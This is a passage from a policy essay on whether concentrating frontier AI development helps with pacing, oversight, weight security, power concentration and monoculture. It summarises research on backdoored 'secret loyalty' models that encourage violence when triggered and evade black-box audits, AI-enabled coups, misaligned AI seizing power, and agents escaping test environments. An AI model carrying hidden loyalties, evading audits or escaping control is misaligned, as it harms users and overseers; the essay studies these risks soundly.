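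Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. If a third of the outsiders' speed in the example came from copying, and they had nothing new to copy, they would need 27 months to reach the dangerous level. The leaders, at half speed, would reach it first, after 24 months, so the agreement would delay it by the full 12 months.

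That example is optimistic because the leaders would still produce new models, just more slowly. It also depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from copying, which nobody outside those companies knows.

### Using a lead to buy time

Some supporters of pacing want to enlarge the lead over China first, so that the leading companies can slow down for longer without being overtaken. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

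Concentration could help turn this lead into time for safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI were level, so neither could pause for long without falling behind the other. But both were several months ahead of the Chinese developers, and they could have used some of that time if they had both slowed down. A single project could use the whole lead without needing an agreement between companies, though its managers might choose to keep racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a leader that is far above the safety threshold never stops racing.

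Whether a lead of 6 to 12 months is enough depends on how long the safety work will take. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have American companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China. Mergers between American companies could at best help them use the lead they have, and wouldn't bring China into an agreement.

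Keeping a lead also conflicts with reaching an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. In their pacing equilibrium, the follower keeps racing until it catches up, and the leader waits for it. American export controls are meant to prevent China from catching up. China may therefore refuse to slow down while it is behind, unless it fears a disaster enough to accept second place or the United States offers it something in return. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed steps by the White House towards a hotline on which the two countries would report AI incidents to each other, but a hotline wouldn't oblige either country to slow down.

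## Are a few developers easier to oversee and to protect from theft?

A government can require precautions that rival companies won't agree on among themselves, but only if its staff can tell whether each company has taken them. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek noted an argument from AI safety researchers that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. A similar argument applies to theft, because fewer developers would have fewer sets of valuable weights to guard.

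### The work of overseeing a developer

California's SB 53 illustrates the paperwork involved in overseeing frontier developers. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model. Each must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Officials have to read these documents, judge whether they are plausible and look into the incidents.

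Testing a model takes rarer skills. According to the think tank IFP, testers must try different tools and instructions to find a model's best performance. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check, for example, whether it failed because a test question was faulty. The federal government's main tester is CAISI, the small Commerce Department centre that assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST, the standards institute that houses it. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

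IFP estimates the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. If the centre spent its entire annual allocation of $10 million on technical staff, it could employ about 28 people. That would be about nine people per frontier developer if there were three developers, but only about three if there were nine.

This division overstates the benefit of having few developers, because some of the work costs the same regardless of their number. Once the centre has built a test for whether a model helps with biological weapons, it can use the test on any developer's model. In IFP's budget for a fully equipped centre, developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million a year, while running them and monitoring the field would cost $13.7 million. Even if the entire $13.7 million were proportional to the number of developers, halving that number would save only 18 percent of the combined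 total.

A regulator's workload also depends on how many models each company releases. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) counted only a handful of models above the computing threshold in the new state laws. It cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Three companies that each release ten models a year could keep a regulator as busy as ten companies that each release three.

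### Size thresholds in the new laws

California, New York and Illinois use training compute and revenue to decide which companies to supervise closely. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and Illinois also include companies that have begun training such a model. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but only large ones need a full safety framework.

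In SB 53, California's legislators wrote that they wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This approach works well if the most dangerous models come from a few rich companies. But the legislators also acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law.

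Fast followers could bring that future closer. If a leader trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and a follower later matched it with one-eleventh of the computing, the follower's model would take about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations and fall below the threshold. The European Union's threshold for general-purpose models, 10²⁵ operations, would cover both.

The revenue test has a different gap, because a new company can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it has sold much. That company could have some of the most dangerous technology and only the lighter duties. SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027, but legislators would have to act on its advice.

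Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that, from 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the law's framework requirements. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. Large developers must also share the administrative costs of the state agency that oversees them. According to BillTrack50, New York's amending bill also makes large developers contribute to the costs of the office responsible.

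If developers pay for their own supervision, the regulator's funding grows along with its workload as more developers enter the market. The number of developers then matters less for the budget, but it still takes time to train more people to test frontier models.

In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a much stronger regime, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers:

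- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could speed up the other three

Under this proposal, either a government agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects would test models. The government could block or reverse a release if the danger was unacceptable. Private testers could expand with the industry, so the proposal depends less on there being few developers than a purely public inspectorate would. But the government would still have to check the testers.

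### A regulator without staff or authority

The United States has only a few developers to watch, but it still lacks a strong overseer. In May 2026, IFP estimated that CAISI had about $15 million, including part of a temporary loan, and needed $84 million to do everything the Trump administration had assigned to it, or $26 million for a minimal version.

Britain has none of the leading developers, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British AISI had almost six times the funding of CAISI, the American centre, and more than three times the staff. System cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found.

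More money would not solve the whole problem, because no law requires companies or other federal agencies to act on the centre's findings. Transformer reported that the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and held up GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre had apparently tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Instead, senior officials and business leaders with access to the president fought over it.

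By November, the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had stopped publishing its research and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence its findings, while others thought a closer link to the president might bring it more money and prominence. In August, the White House had also finished a voluntary framework for testing models but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

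When oversight staff are scarce, three developers are easier to inspect than nine, but inspectors who can't publish their findings or delay a release offer little protection in either case.

### How large companies can capture a regulator

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Vipra and Korinek expected concentration to make this more likely, because a few companies with a very large market have much to gain from lobbying. If a safety rule would cost an industry of two equal companies $1 billion, each would lose $500 million and have good reason to spend heavily on fighting the rule, whereas each of 50 equal companies would lose $20 million and may hope that the others will pay for the lobbyists.

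When companies capture regulation, the rules can be too weak or too strict. Vipra and Korinek report that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the businesses that use general-purpose models rather than the companies that make them. A large company can also benefit from strict rules, since part of the cost of complying is fixed. An annual audit that cost $10 million would take 2 percent of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, but less than 0.02 percent at Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in July 2026.

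Expertise gives the companies influence even when they don't lobby. IFP describes a large information gap between industry and government, which exists because developers keep much of what they know secret from competitors. Government pay scales also make it hard to hire senior researchers. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Researchers with that kind of background understand the models they test, but in a concentrated industry most of them will have worked for one of the companies they inspect, or may hope to later.

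A regulator may also hesitate to suspend a company that many others depend on. If one of two equal developers were suspended, the other would have to double its output immediately to serve the whole market, while in a market of ten, the remaining nine would only have to absorb a tenth. Fines are easier to impose but may be too small to deter a large developer. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Anthropic's revenue in July was running at about $1 million every eight minutes.

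The controls on Mythos and Fable suggest that even the largest developers can be regulated, since the government acted against the company with the highest revenue. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. In April, the White House had removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly out of hostility to the company, according to Transformer. With only a few developers, almost every regulatory decision helps or hurts a particular company, and officials' feelings about that company can outweigh the technical evidence. Amodei's June proposal would limit the power to block releases to the four dangers he identifies and add protections against political favouritism.

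### Who else would notice?

Rival developers help oversee each other. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a merger would leave fewer people with both the skill to expose malpractice and a reason to do so. Suppose each rival has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a danger that a developer has hidden. The chance that at least one notices is 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴) with four rivals, compared with 30 percent with one.

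A regulator can also compare developers when there are several of them. If one company says it can't monitor its models during training and two others already do, even an official with no technical background can see that the excuse is weak.

Employees can fill part of this gap. The state laws protect staff who report catastrophic dangers, and Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel that sends the reporting employee monthly updates. But speaking up is riskier in an industry with few employers, because a researcher who angers one of three has lost a third of the job market, and a researcher at a single project could lose all of it.

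### The accusation that safety rules protect incumbents

When Amodei published his June proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, and these came within weeks. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argued that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing and complicated compliance. He thought the rules would drive out smaller firms and open-weight models, and push their customers towards companies such as Anthropic.

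Karpf made a different criticism in September. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and that regulation can change those incentives. But he objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of a company preparing to go public.

Amodei has replied that Anthropic has long supported well-considered regulation, even when this led to accusations of hype or regulatory capture. In the June essay, he wrote that he had favoured transparency laws in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and stricter rules might have created useless paperwork while missing the real risks. He considered stricter rules justified once Mythos had shown what a model could do in cybersecurity.

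OpenAI has supported regulation too. It endorsed the Illinois law, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", and asked policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money and support.

Miller's example of a victim is a ten-person start-up, but the existing state laws would barely affect a company that small, because it is unlikely to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or to earn $500 million. His argument is stronger for a company just above those thresholds, which must pay for the same kind of audit as Anthropic out of much lower revenue.

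California and New York both weakened their AI laws while revising them, which doesn't suggest that large companies have been securing ever stricter rules. California State Assembly records show that SB 53's sponsors responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping independent audits. In New York, an amendment cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to the same level as in Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The higher threshold helps mid-sized companies rather than keeping them out of the market. But the lack of audits and the lower fines also help the largest developers, so those companies may have used their influence to weaken the laws.

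### The chance of losing at least one set of weights

The case for concentration is simpler for theft. Suppose that each of n developers has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its weights over some period. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Developers | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 9 | 61% |

A single theft can cause serious harm, but how much depends on which model the thief takes. If open-weight models are six months behind the leaders, a criminal who steals the best model gets it about six months before a free equivalent is available. Stealing from a developer five months behind the leaders gives the criminal a head start of only about one month.

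Some developers protect themselves from theft better than others, which affects which mergers would help. Suppose five developers have independent theft risks of 2, 2, 5, 10 and 30 percent. The chance of at least one theft is 43 percent. Merging the two safest into one developer with a 2 percent risk lowers that chance only to 41 percent. If the developer with the 30 percent risk left the market instead, the chance would fall to 18 percent.

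But the same five companies could stay separate and improve their security. If the weakest reduced its risk from 30 to 10 percent, the total would fall to 26 percent. Forethought suggests that the US government could provide strong security to several developers or require them to have it, and that better technology could make that security cheaper. Amodei's June proposal would require developers of advanced models to meet security standards and regularly test their defences against simulated attacks. A minimum standard could therefore produce much of the benefit of a merger, if regulators could enforce it.

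### Shared suppliers

The formula also assumes that thefts are unrelated. But developers buy software, cloud computing and other services from outside companies, and a break-in at a shared supplier could expose several developers at once.

Suppose each of five developers still has a 10 percent risk of theft, but about half of it comes from one supplier that serves them all. Thieves have a 5 percent chance of using the supplier to rob all five, and otherwise each developer has a risk of about 5.3 percent. Compared with the case where thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft falls from 41 percent to 28 percent, so merging the developers would reduce it by less. But the chance that all five lose their weights rises from one in 100,000 to 5 percent. If the supplier were the only source of risk, the number of developers would not affect the chance of a theft.

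### More staff and more determined thieves

According to Forethought, some parts of a developer that attackers can target, such as security systems, increase with the number of projects, so a merger reduces them. Others, such as employees and buildings, increase with total size.

Suppose every employee with access to the weights has a one in 10,000 chance each year of leaking them, through bribery, blackmail or carelessness. If three developers each have 1,000 such employees, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 26 percent. Merging the developers doesn't change that risk if all 3,000 employees keep their access. If the government then expands access to 5,000 people, the risk rises to 39 percent. If it limits access to 500 people, the risk falls to 5 percent, though three separate developers could restrict access too.

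A merged developer would have more money for security than any of the developers that formed it, and a government project could also use the state's own protections. But either one's model would be a more valuable target. Forethought expects a single project to attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, which would leave less time to build defences. In the simple example, merging five developers lowers the risk from 41 to 10 percent only if attackers try no harder than before. The benefit would disappear if the merged project's own risk reached 41 percent, or just 19 percent if only two developers had merged.

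Better defences should stop many criminal groups, which have limited skill and money. China has far more of both, and a merger of American developers could convince its government that stealing the merged developer's model weights was urgent. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to keep weights from spreading to many groups than to keep them from China, and finds the overall effect on theft unclear.

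### What the public knows about developers' security

Outsiders can't easily tell how close today's developers are to the 10 percent in these examples. AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments twice in 2026, but that is little evidence of how well the company keeps thieves out. Anthropic delayed pretraining in November partly to improve the security of its weights, so its managers evidently thought the existing protection could be better.

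State laws in California and Illinois require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but California lets them remove details from the published versions to protect their cybersecurity. The exemption is sensible because a full account would help attackers, but it also prevents customers and researchers from comparing companies' security.

The laws also exclude most thefts from the incidents that developers must report. Both states count the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, or if the thief goes on to cause a catastrophe. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly for research, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident in either state.

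## Does concentration give a few people too much power?

If one company or government office had far better AI than everyone else, the few people in charge of it could gain an advantage over competitors, courts and elected officials. Security against theft would not prevent this, because those people are entitled to use the model.

Amodei has expressed unease about his own position. In February 2026, he said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). In a January essay, he wrote that he and Anthropic's six co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge would shrink their fortunes, but they would still decide what Anthropic builds and whom it sells to.

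*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the worst case, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a country. It identifies three things that would make this easier: exclusive access to the most capable systems, AI workers that obey only their leaders, and models with hidden loyalties. A few people could also gain power more gradually, by deciding who may buy AI services or by working closely with a government.

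### Exclusive access to the best systems

A group trying to seize power with AI would need systems for hacking, planning or weapons design that its opponents couldn't match. A sole developer could keep such systems to itself because it would face no competitive pressure to sell them. At the 2026 pace of AI development, its lead over open-weight models would be about six months, or longer if its models sped up its research.

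If three developers were as close in capability as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in late 2026, the group's opponents could get a comparable system from another company. Ten equal developers would give them nine alternatives. But ten developers would offer little protection if one were a year ahead.

More developers also means more leaders who might attempt a coup. Suppose each developer's leaders have a 1 percent chance of trying, and a sole developer's attempt would succeed half the time, for a total risk of 0.5 percent. With three developers, the chance of at least one attempt is about 3 percent, so the total risk is lower than with one developer only if rivals cut the chance of success below 17 percent. With ten, they must cut it below about 5 percent. Reductions that large are plausible if the developers are about equally capable, since a coup requires superiority over everyone else.

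### AI workers instead of people who could refuse

Coups have always needed soldiers and officials, and some of them refuse. If a plot depends on 20 people and each has an independent 80 percent chance of going along with it, the chance that all 20 do is about 1 percent. If obedient AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 33 percent. Similarly, fewer employees at a company would know about a secret project if AI did most of the work.

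Protection against an illegal plot that relies on military AI depends on how many suppliers the government uses, which may be fewer than the number of developers. Suppose the plot needs all of an army's AI systems to follow an illegal order, and each supplier's models have an independent 50 percent chance of obeying. The chance that they all obey is 50 percent with one supplier, 12.5 percent with three and about 0.1 percent with ten. A government could undo this protection by requiring every supplier to remove the same safeguards.

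### Models with secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without telling its users or auditors. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) distinguishes narrow loyalties, which a specific trigger activates, from broad ones, in which the model looks for opportunities to act on them in every conversation. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended, so it wasn't a secret loyalty by this definition, but the behaviour shows what one might look like.

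In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) deliberately gave a secret loyalty to three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-2.5 model. They trained the models to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit a certain politician, but only when a user already held extreme views of that kind. The training data also included similar conversations in which the models should refuse, either because the user wasn't extreme or because the act would benefit a different politician.

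In new test conversations, all three models encouraged the user about 70 percent of the time when the trigger was present. They did so at most 2.5 percent of the time without the trigger, and at most 1 percent of the time for other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty by talking to the models. They used five techniques, including asking direct questions and supplying the start of an answer for the model to continue. None revealed the loyalty in any model, even when the auditor knew the trigger. When the auditor knew the politician's name instead, the best technique succeeded 17 percent of the time. An automated auditing system also could not tell the altered models from ordinary ones unless it was given both the name and the trigger.

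Checking the training data worked much better. Another AI model rated random samples for suspicious content and picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, though it was less precise at that level. This defence may fail against a more careful attacker, since other experiments have passed traits to models through data that looked harmless. The models tested here were also small and had a narrow loyalty, and nobody has shown that current methods can create a broad one.

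If there were only one developer, most of the experts who could find a secret loyalty would work for the organisation that might have created it. With three or ten developers, more experts would be independent of that organisation, but they could normally only talk to its model, which is the kind of audit that failed. They would need access to the model's training data, which companies don't usually give competitors. Outside auditors with that access would therefore help more than additional rivals.

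Rivals are still useful as suppliers of monitoring tools. Someone who can tamper with a model's training might also tamper with the developer's own monitor, so the research agenda recommends that governments obtain monitoring tools separately from the systems the tools monitor.

### Control over who may buy AI

Competition gives companies a reason to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. Forethought expects a single project to offer less access to its AI because it would lack that incentive. Forethought considers this a serious loss of power for everyone outside the project, since future systems could do much more for their users than today's chatbots.

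The 2026 release of Anthropic's Mythos models shows how a company and a government can both restrict access. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia were among the organisations that received the first version in April. According to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026), Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 more, which would have more than doubled the number of users, but the White House objected.

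On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to limit Mythos and Fable to US nationals. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, Bloomberg, 2026). Later that month, the government let it restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (*Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, Engadget). Fable 5 remained unavailable for longer.

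If a sole developer refuses a customer, that customer has no access to the frontier. With more developers, the customer has more alternatives. This helps against one company's prejudice or commercial interest, but not against a government order that covers every developer, or if companies adopt the same restrictions. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a handful of companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier.

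### Close ties with a government

Forethought expects a single project to become more closely integrated with the US government than any of several projects would, because a president has time to deal closely with only a few companies. The project would gain state resources, and the project and the government would become less able to check each other.

With three developers, the government can punish one and buy from the others. In April 2026, Anthropic could not win Pentagon contracts because of a dispute with the department, though it could still work with other agencies. But a company whose model has a rare ability also has influence over officials. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quoted an official who complained that Anthropic was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government".

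With ten equal developers, no company would be essential, so each would have less influence over the government. But each would also be less able to refuse an improper request from the government, which could easily replace it.

### Should there be one western project?

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The same year, in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading American developers would "voluntarily" merge under government leadership. He argued that private companies could not defend themselves against the espionage they would face.

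In their work for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered either merging all western frontier projects or closing all but one, and compared the likely effects on racing, security and power.

A single project would probably reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also gives companies some reason to publish safety research and expose each other's faults.

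The effect on the race with China is less clear. Combining American computing power could lengthen the US lead and leave more time to slow down later. But a merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might respond by centralising its development, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

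Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 30, so the lead is 6 months. If a merger makes American progress a third faster, the United States gets there in 18 months and the lead grows to 12. If China then speeds up by a third as well, it gets there in 22.5 months and the lead shrinks to 4.5. If China speeds up by half, the lead is only 2 months. In this example, the merger lengthens the lead only if China speeds up by less than a quarter.

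Hadshar and Davidson also find the effect on theft unclear, but they are more confident that a merged project would concentrate power. They fear this could lead to a permanent dictatorship, or leave too few people with a say in the kind of future that AI creates.

They tentatively conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good. They think regulation could handle much of the racing between western companies, and that the government could help several developers protect their weights, but they stress that they could be wrong about both. They also think that how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

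Some people favour centralisation because they think it will happen anyway, and would rather design the project carefully now. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high training costs lead to fewer developers but not necessarily to just one, and that a government can work with companies through contracts. They also suggest ways to stop a leading developer from gaining overwhelming power. For example, the government could require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best model.

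### The verdict depends on the risk of losing control

Hadshar and Davidson might reach the opposite conclusion if they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI higher. Their estimate is below 10 percent, and they acknowledge that many people's estimates are higher.

Suppose a single project would reduce the risk of losing control of AI by a fifth but raise the risk of dictatorship from 3 to 6 percent. If the risk of losing control is 5 percent with several projects, a single project lowers it by 1 percentage point but adds 3 points of dictatorship risk. If the risk of losing control is 40 percent with several projects, a single project lowers it by 8 points and still adds 3 points of dictatorship risk. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad would favour a single project when the risk of losing control with several projects is above 15 percent, or above 7.5 percent if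 they consider losing control twice as bad.

This calculation also depends on how much a single project would reduce the risk. If the project reduced the risk by only a twentieth, the initial risk would have to be 60 percent to justify the project. Hadshar and Davidson expect the reduction to be small, mainly because of China's likely response.

Critics of this analysis reply that every additional project is another chance to build an AI that escapes control, even if nobody races. They also argue that the analysis should compare projects at the same level of capability rather than on the same date, because a merged project might reach a dangerous level sooner, with less safety research to draw on. This second point counts against centralisation unless the merged project uses its lead to slow down.

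A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a group using AI to seize power would have to trust its systems and could not easily keep them under human control. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. If so, concentrating power would also raise the risk of losing control, and the example above is too favourable to a single project.

### Power without rivals

*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a dominant AI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels that corrupts whoever holds it. The essay is deliberately one-sided. Cotton-Barratt thinks that people behave well partly because they depend on others who can object, and that great power removes this pressure. The essay also argues that an organisation with the power to take over the world would attract people who want to control it.

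Cotton-Barratt argues that such a project would wrong other people even if it treated them well, because they would have no say over its power and would depend on its goodwill. This objection doesn't depend on predicting a coup, so evidence that the project's leaders were trustworthy would not fully answer it. An international project would be better, but it would need the consent of ordinary citizens, which would be hard to get if AI advanced quickly.

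Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about state projects in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argue that a system strong enough to defeat a rival superpower would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home. A race would make this worse because the government would have to build the system quickly and in secret, without consulting the public.

### When several companies are no better than one

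Cotton-Barratt thinks several projects would ease much of this concern but warns that a small number of them could collude. The conditions that help three companies agree to slow down would also help them agree on lobbying or on which politicians to support.

The owners of a few AI developers might gain too much power even without an agreement between them. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar discussed a future in which elections continue but a small group of oligarchs makes the important decisions. Voters accept this because AI is making them rich. Having three developers, or even ten, would not prevent this if their owners had similar interests.

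A single government can also have power over several companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. If each were counted as one firm, these shares alone would give an HHI of 5,875, regardless of how many developers each contained. The blueprint proposes that mid-sized countries build frontier models together. This would create another centre of power, which the US government couldn't control as easily as it could a new American company.

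Some critics of the AI companies would prefer public ownership. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that founders who promised to develop AI for humanity's benefit ended up serving investors. They would turn the companies' research operations into public laboratories under congressional oversight, and run the data centres like electricity or water utilities, if the companies failed financially. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, also objects to leaving oligarchs in control of the technology, but doesn't make nationalisation depend on the companies failing.

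A public body could be more accountable than three private companies, because voters can replace the politicians who oversee it but not Anthropic's managers. Readers of Schneier and Sanders's essay replied that the current administration would use such a body for authoritarian control. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer objects more broadly that every major technology has prompted similar calls for political control in the name of safety or other public goals.

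The case for public ownership is strongest for an open laboratory that Congress can inspect and weakest for a secret military project. But during a crisis, a government could make an open laboratory secret and put it under military control, and by then there might be no independent developer left.

### How to limit a central project

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for developers and governments. They say developers should train models to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties and restrict access to versions without safeguards. Developers should also publish what their models can do and share advanced capabilities with several independent groups. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup. Governments should also avoid concentrating AI development in a single project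 unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

If a government creates such a project anyway, it could limit the project to pretraining and safety testing. In one detailed version of this design, only the project may increase the computing used for pretraining. The project tests each model for catastrophic dangers and may train it further only for that testing and its own research. More than five private companies then adapt the models, test them for particular uses and sell access. The project can't sell services, charge monopoly prices or spend profits on lobbying.

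This would end the western race in pretraining while leaving customers a choice of suppliers. But developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so the private companies could still race on that. The project would also keep advanced research systems for its own use. Someone must also decide which companies get access, and could reward allies with it, as Cotton-Barratt notes of a similar design.

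*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes further limits for a project under direct US government control. A board would have to approve firm limits on the authority of AI systems that do research, and oversight would increase as those systems sped up the work. The report also warns that the government might buy so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Private companies could then neither replace the project nor build a model to check its work.

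Forethought hasn't seen a plan robust enough to stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules. If a company breaks its promises to customers, they can switch to a rival, but a central project would have no western rival. Its rules would hold only if courts, legislators or the armed forces could still enforce them, so these institutions would need their own technical staff and AI systems that the project could not switch off.

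## Does reliance on a few models cause failures everywhere at once?

Courts and legislators could buy their own AI systems and still lose them at the same moment as everyone else, if all the systems came from one company or had the same fault. Monoculture means widespread reliance on the same system or on systems that fail in the same way. It covers three different problems:

- An outage at one provider cuts off its customers until service returns.
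- A flaw in one model affects everyone who uses it, even while the service is running normally.
- Models from different companies have similar flaws, so switching to a competitor doesn't help.

A merger between frontier developers would make the first two problems larger. The third can arise in a market with many developers.

### Five services that fail 1 percent of the time

Suppose five hospitals each use an AI service that fails in 1 percent of trials. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in ten billion trials (0.01⁵). If the services share one model and fail whenever it does, all five fail together once in a hundred trials.

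| Arrangement | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Half of each service's risk comes from a shared cause | 3.0% | 1 in 200 |
| One shared model | 1.0% | 1 in 100 |

The expected number of failures per trial is 0.05 in every row. With a shared model, failures occur in fewer trials, but they hit every hospital at once, so none can take another's patients. If damage rises with the square of the number of hospitals affected, the expected damage is nearly five times as high with a shared model as with independent ones. The middle row is the most relevant to AI, because services from different companies can still share a cause of failure.

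### Outages in 2026

On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex for about 34 minutes, and that OpenAI later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem for Claude's errors. Grok's outage was the longest, at three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026) put complaints about ChatGPT at more than 35,000 in the United States and 2,800 in India. Complaints are only a rough guide to how many people lost access.

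Single outages are common, but Walker (*Widespread AI outage underway*, 2026) called it unusual for all three services to fail at once. If each were down 2 percent of the time, all three would be down together by chance for about four minutes a year. The overlap on September 3 lasted about half an hour, which is long for a coincidence. But busy hours strain every service, and people who leave a failing chatbot may overload the next one.

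Grok's developer, xAI, confirmed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "compute partners", so other companies evidently relied on the site too. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* noted that the providers had identified no common cause. The overlap shows that three providers can fail at the same time, but it does not establish that they share a weak point.

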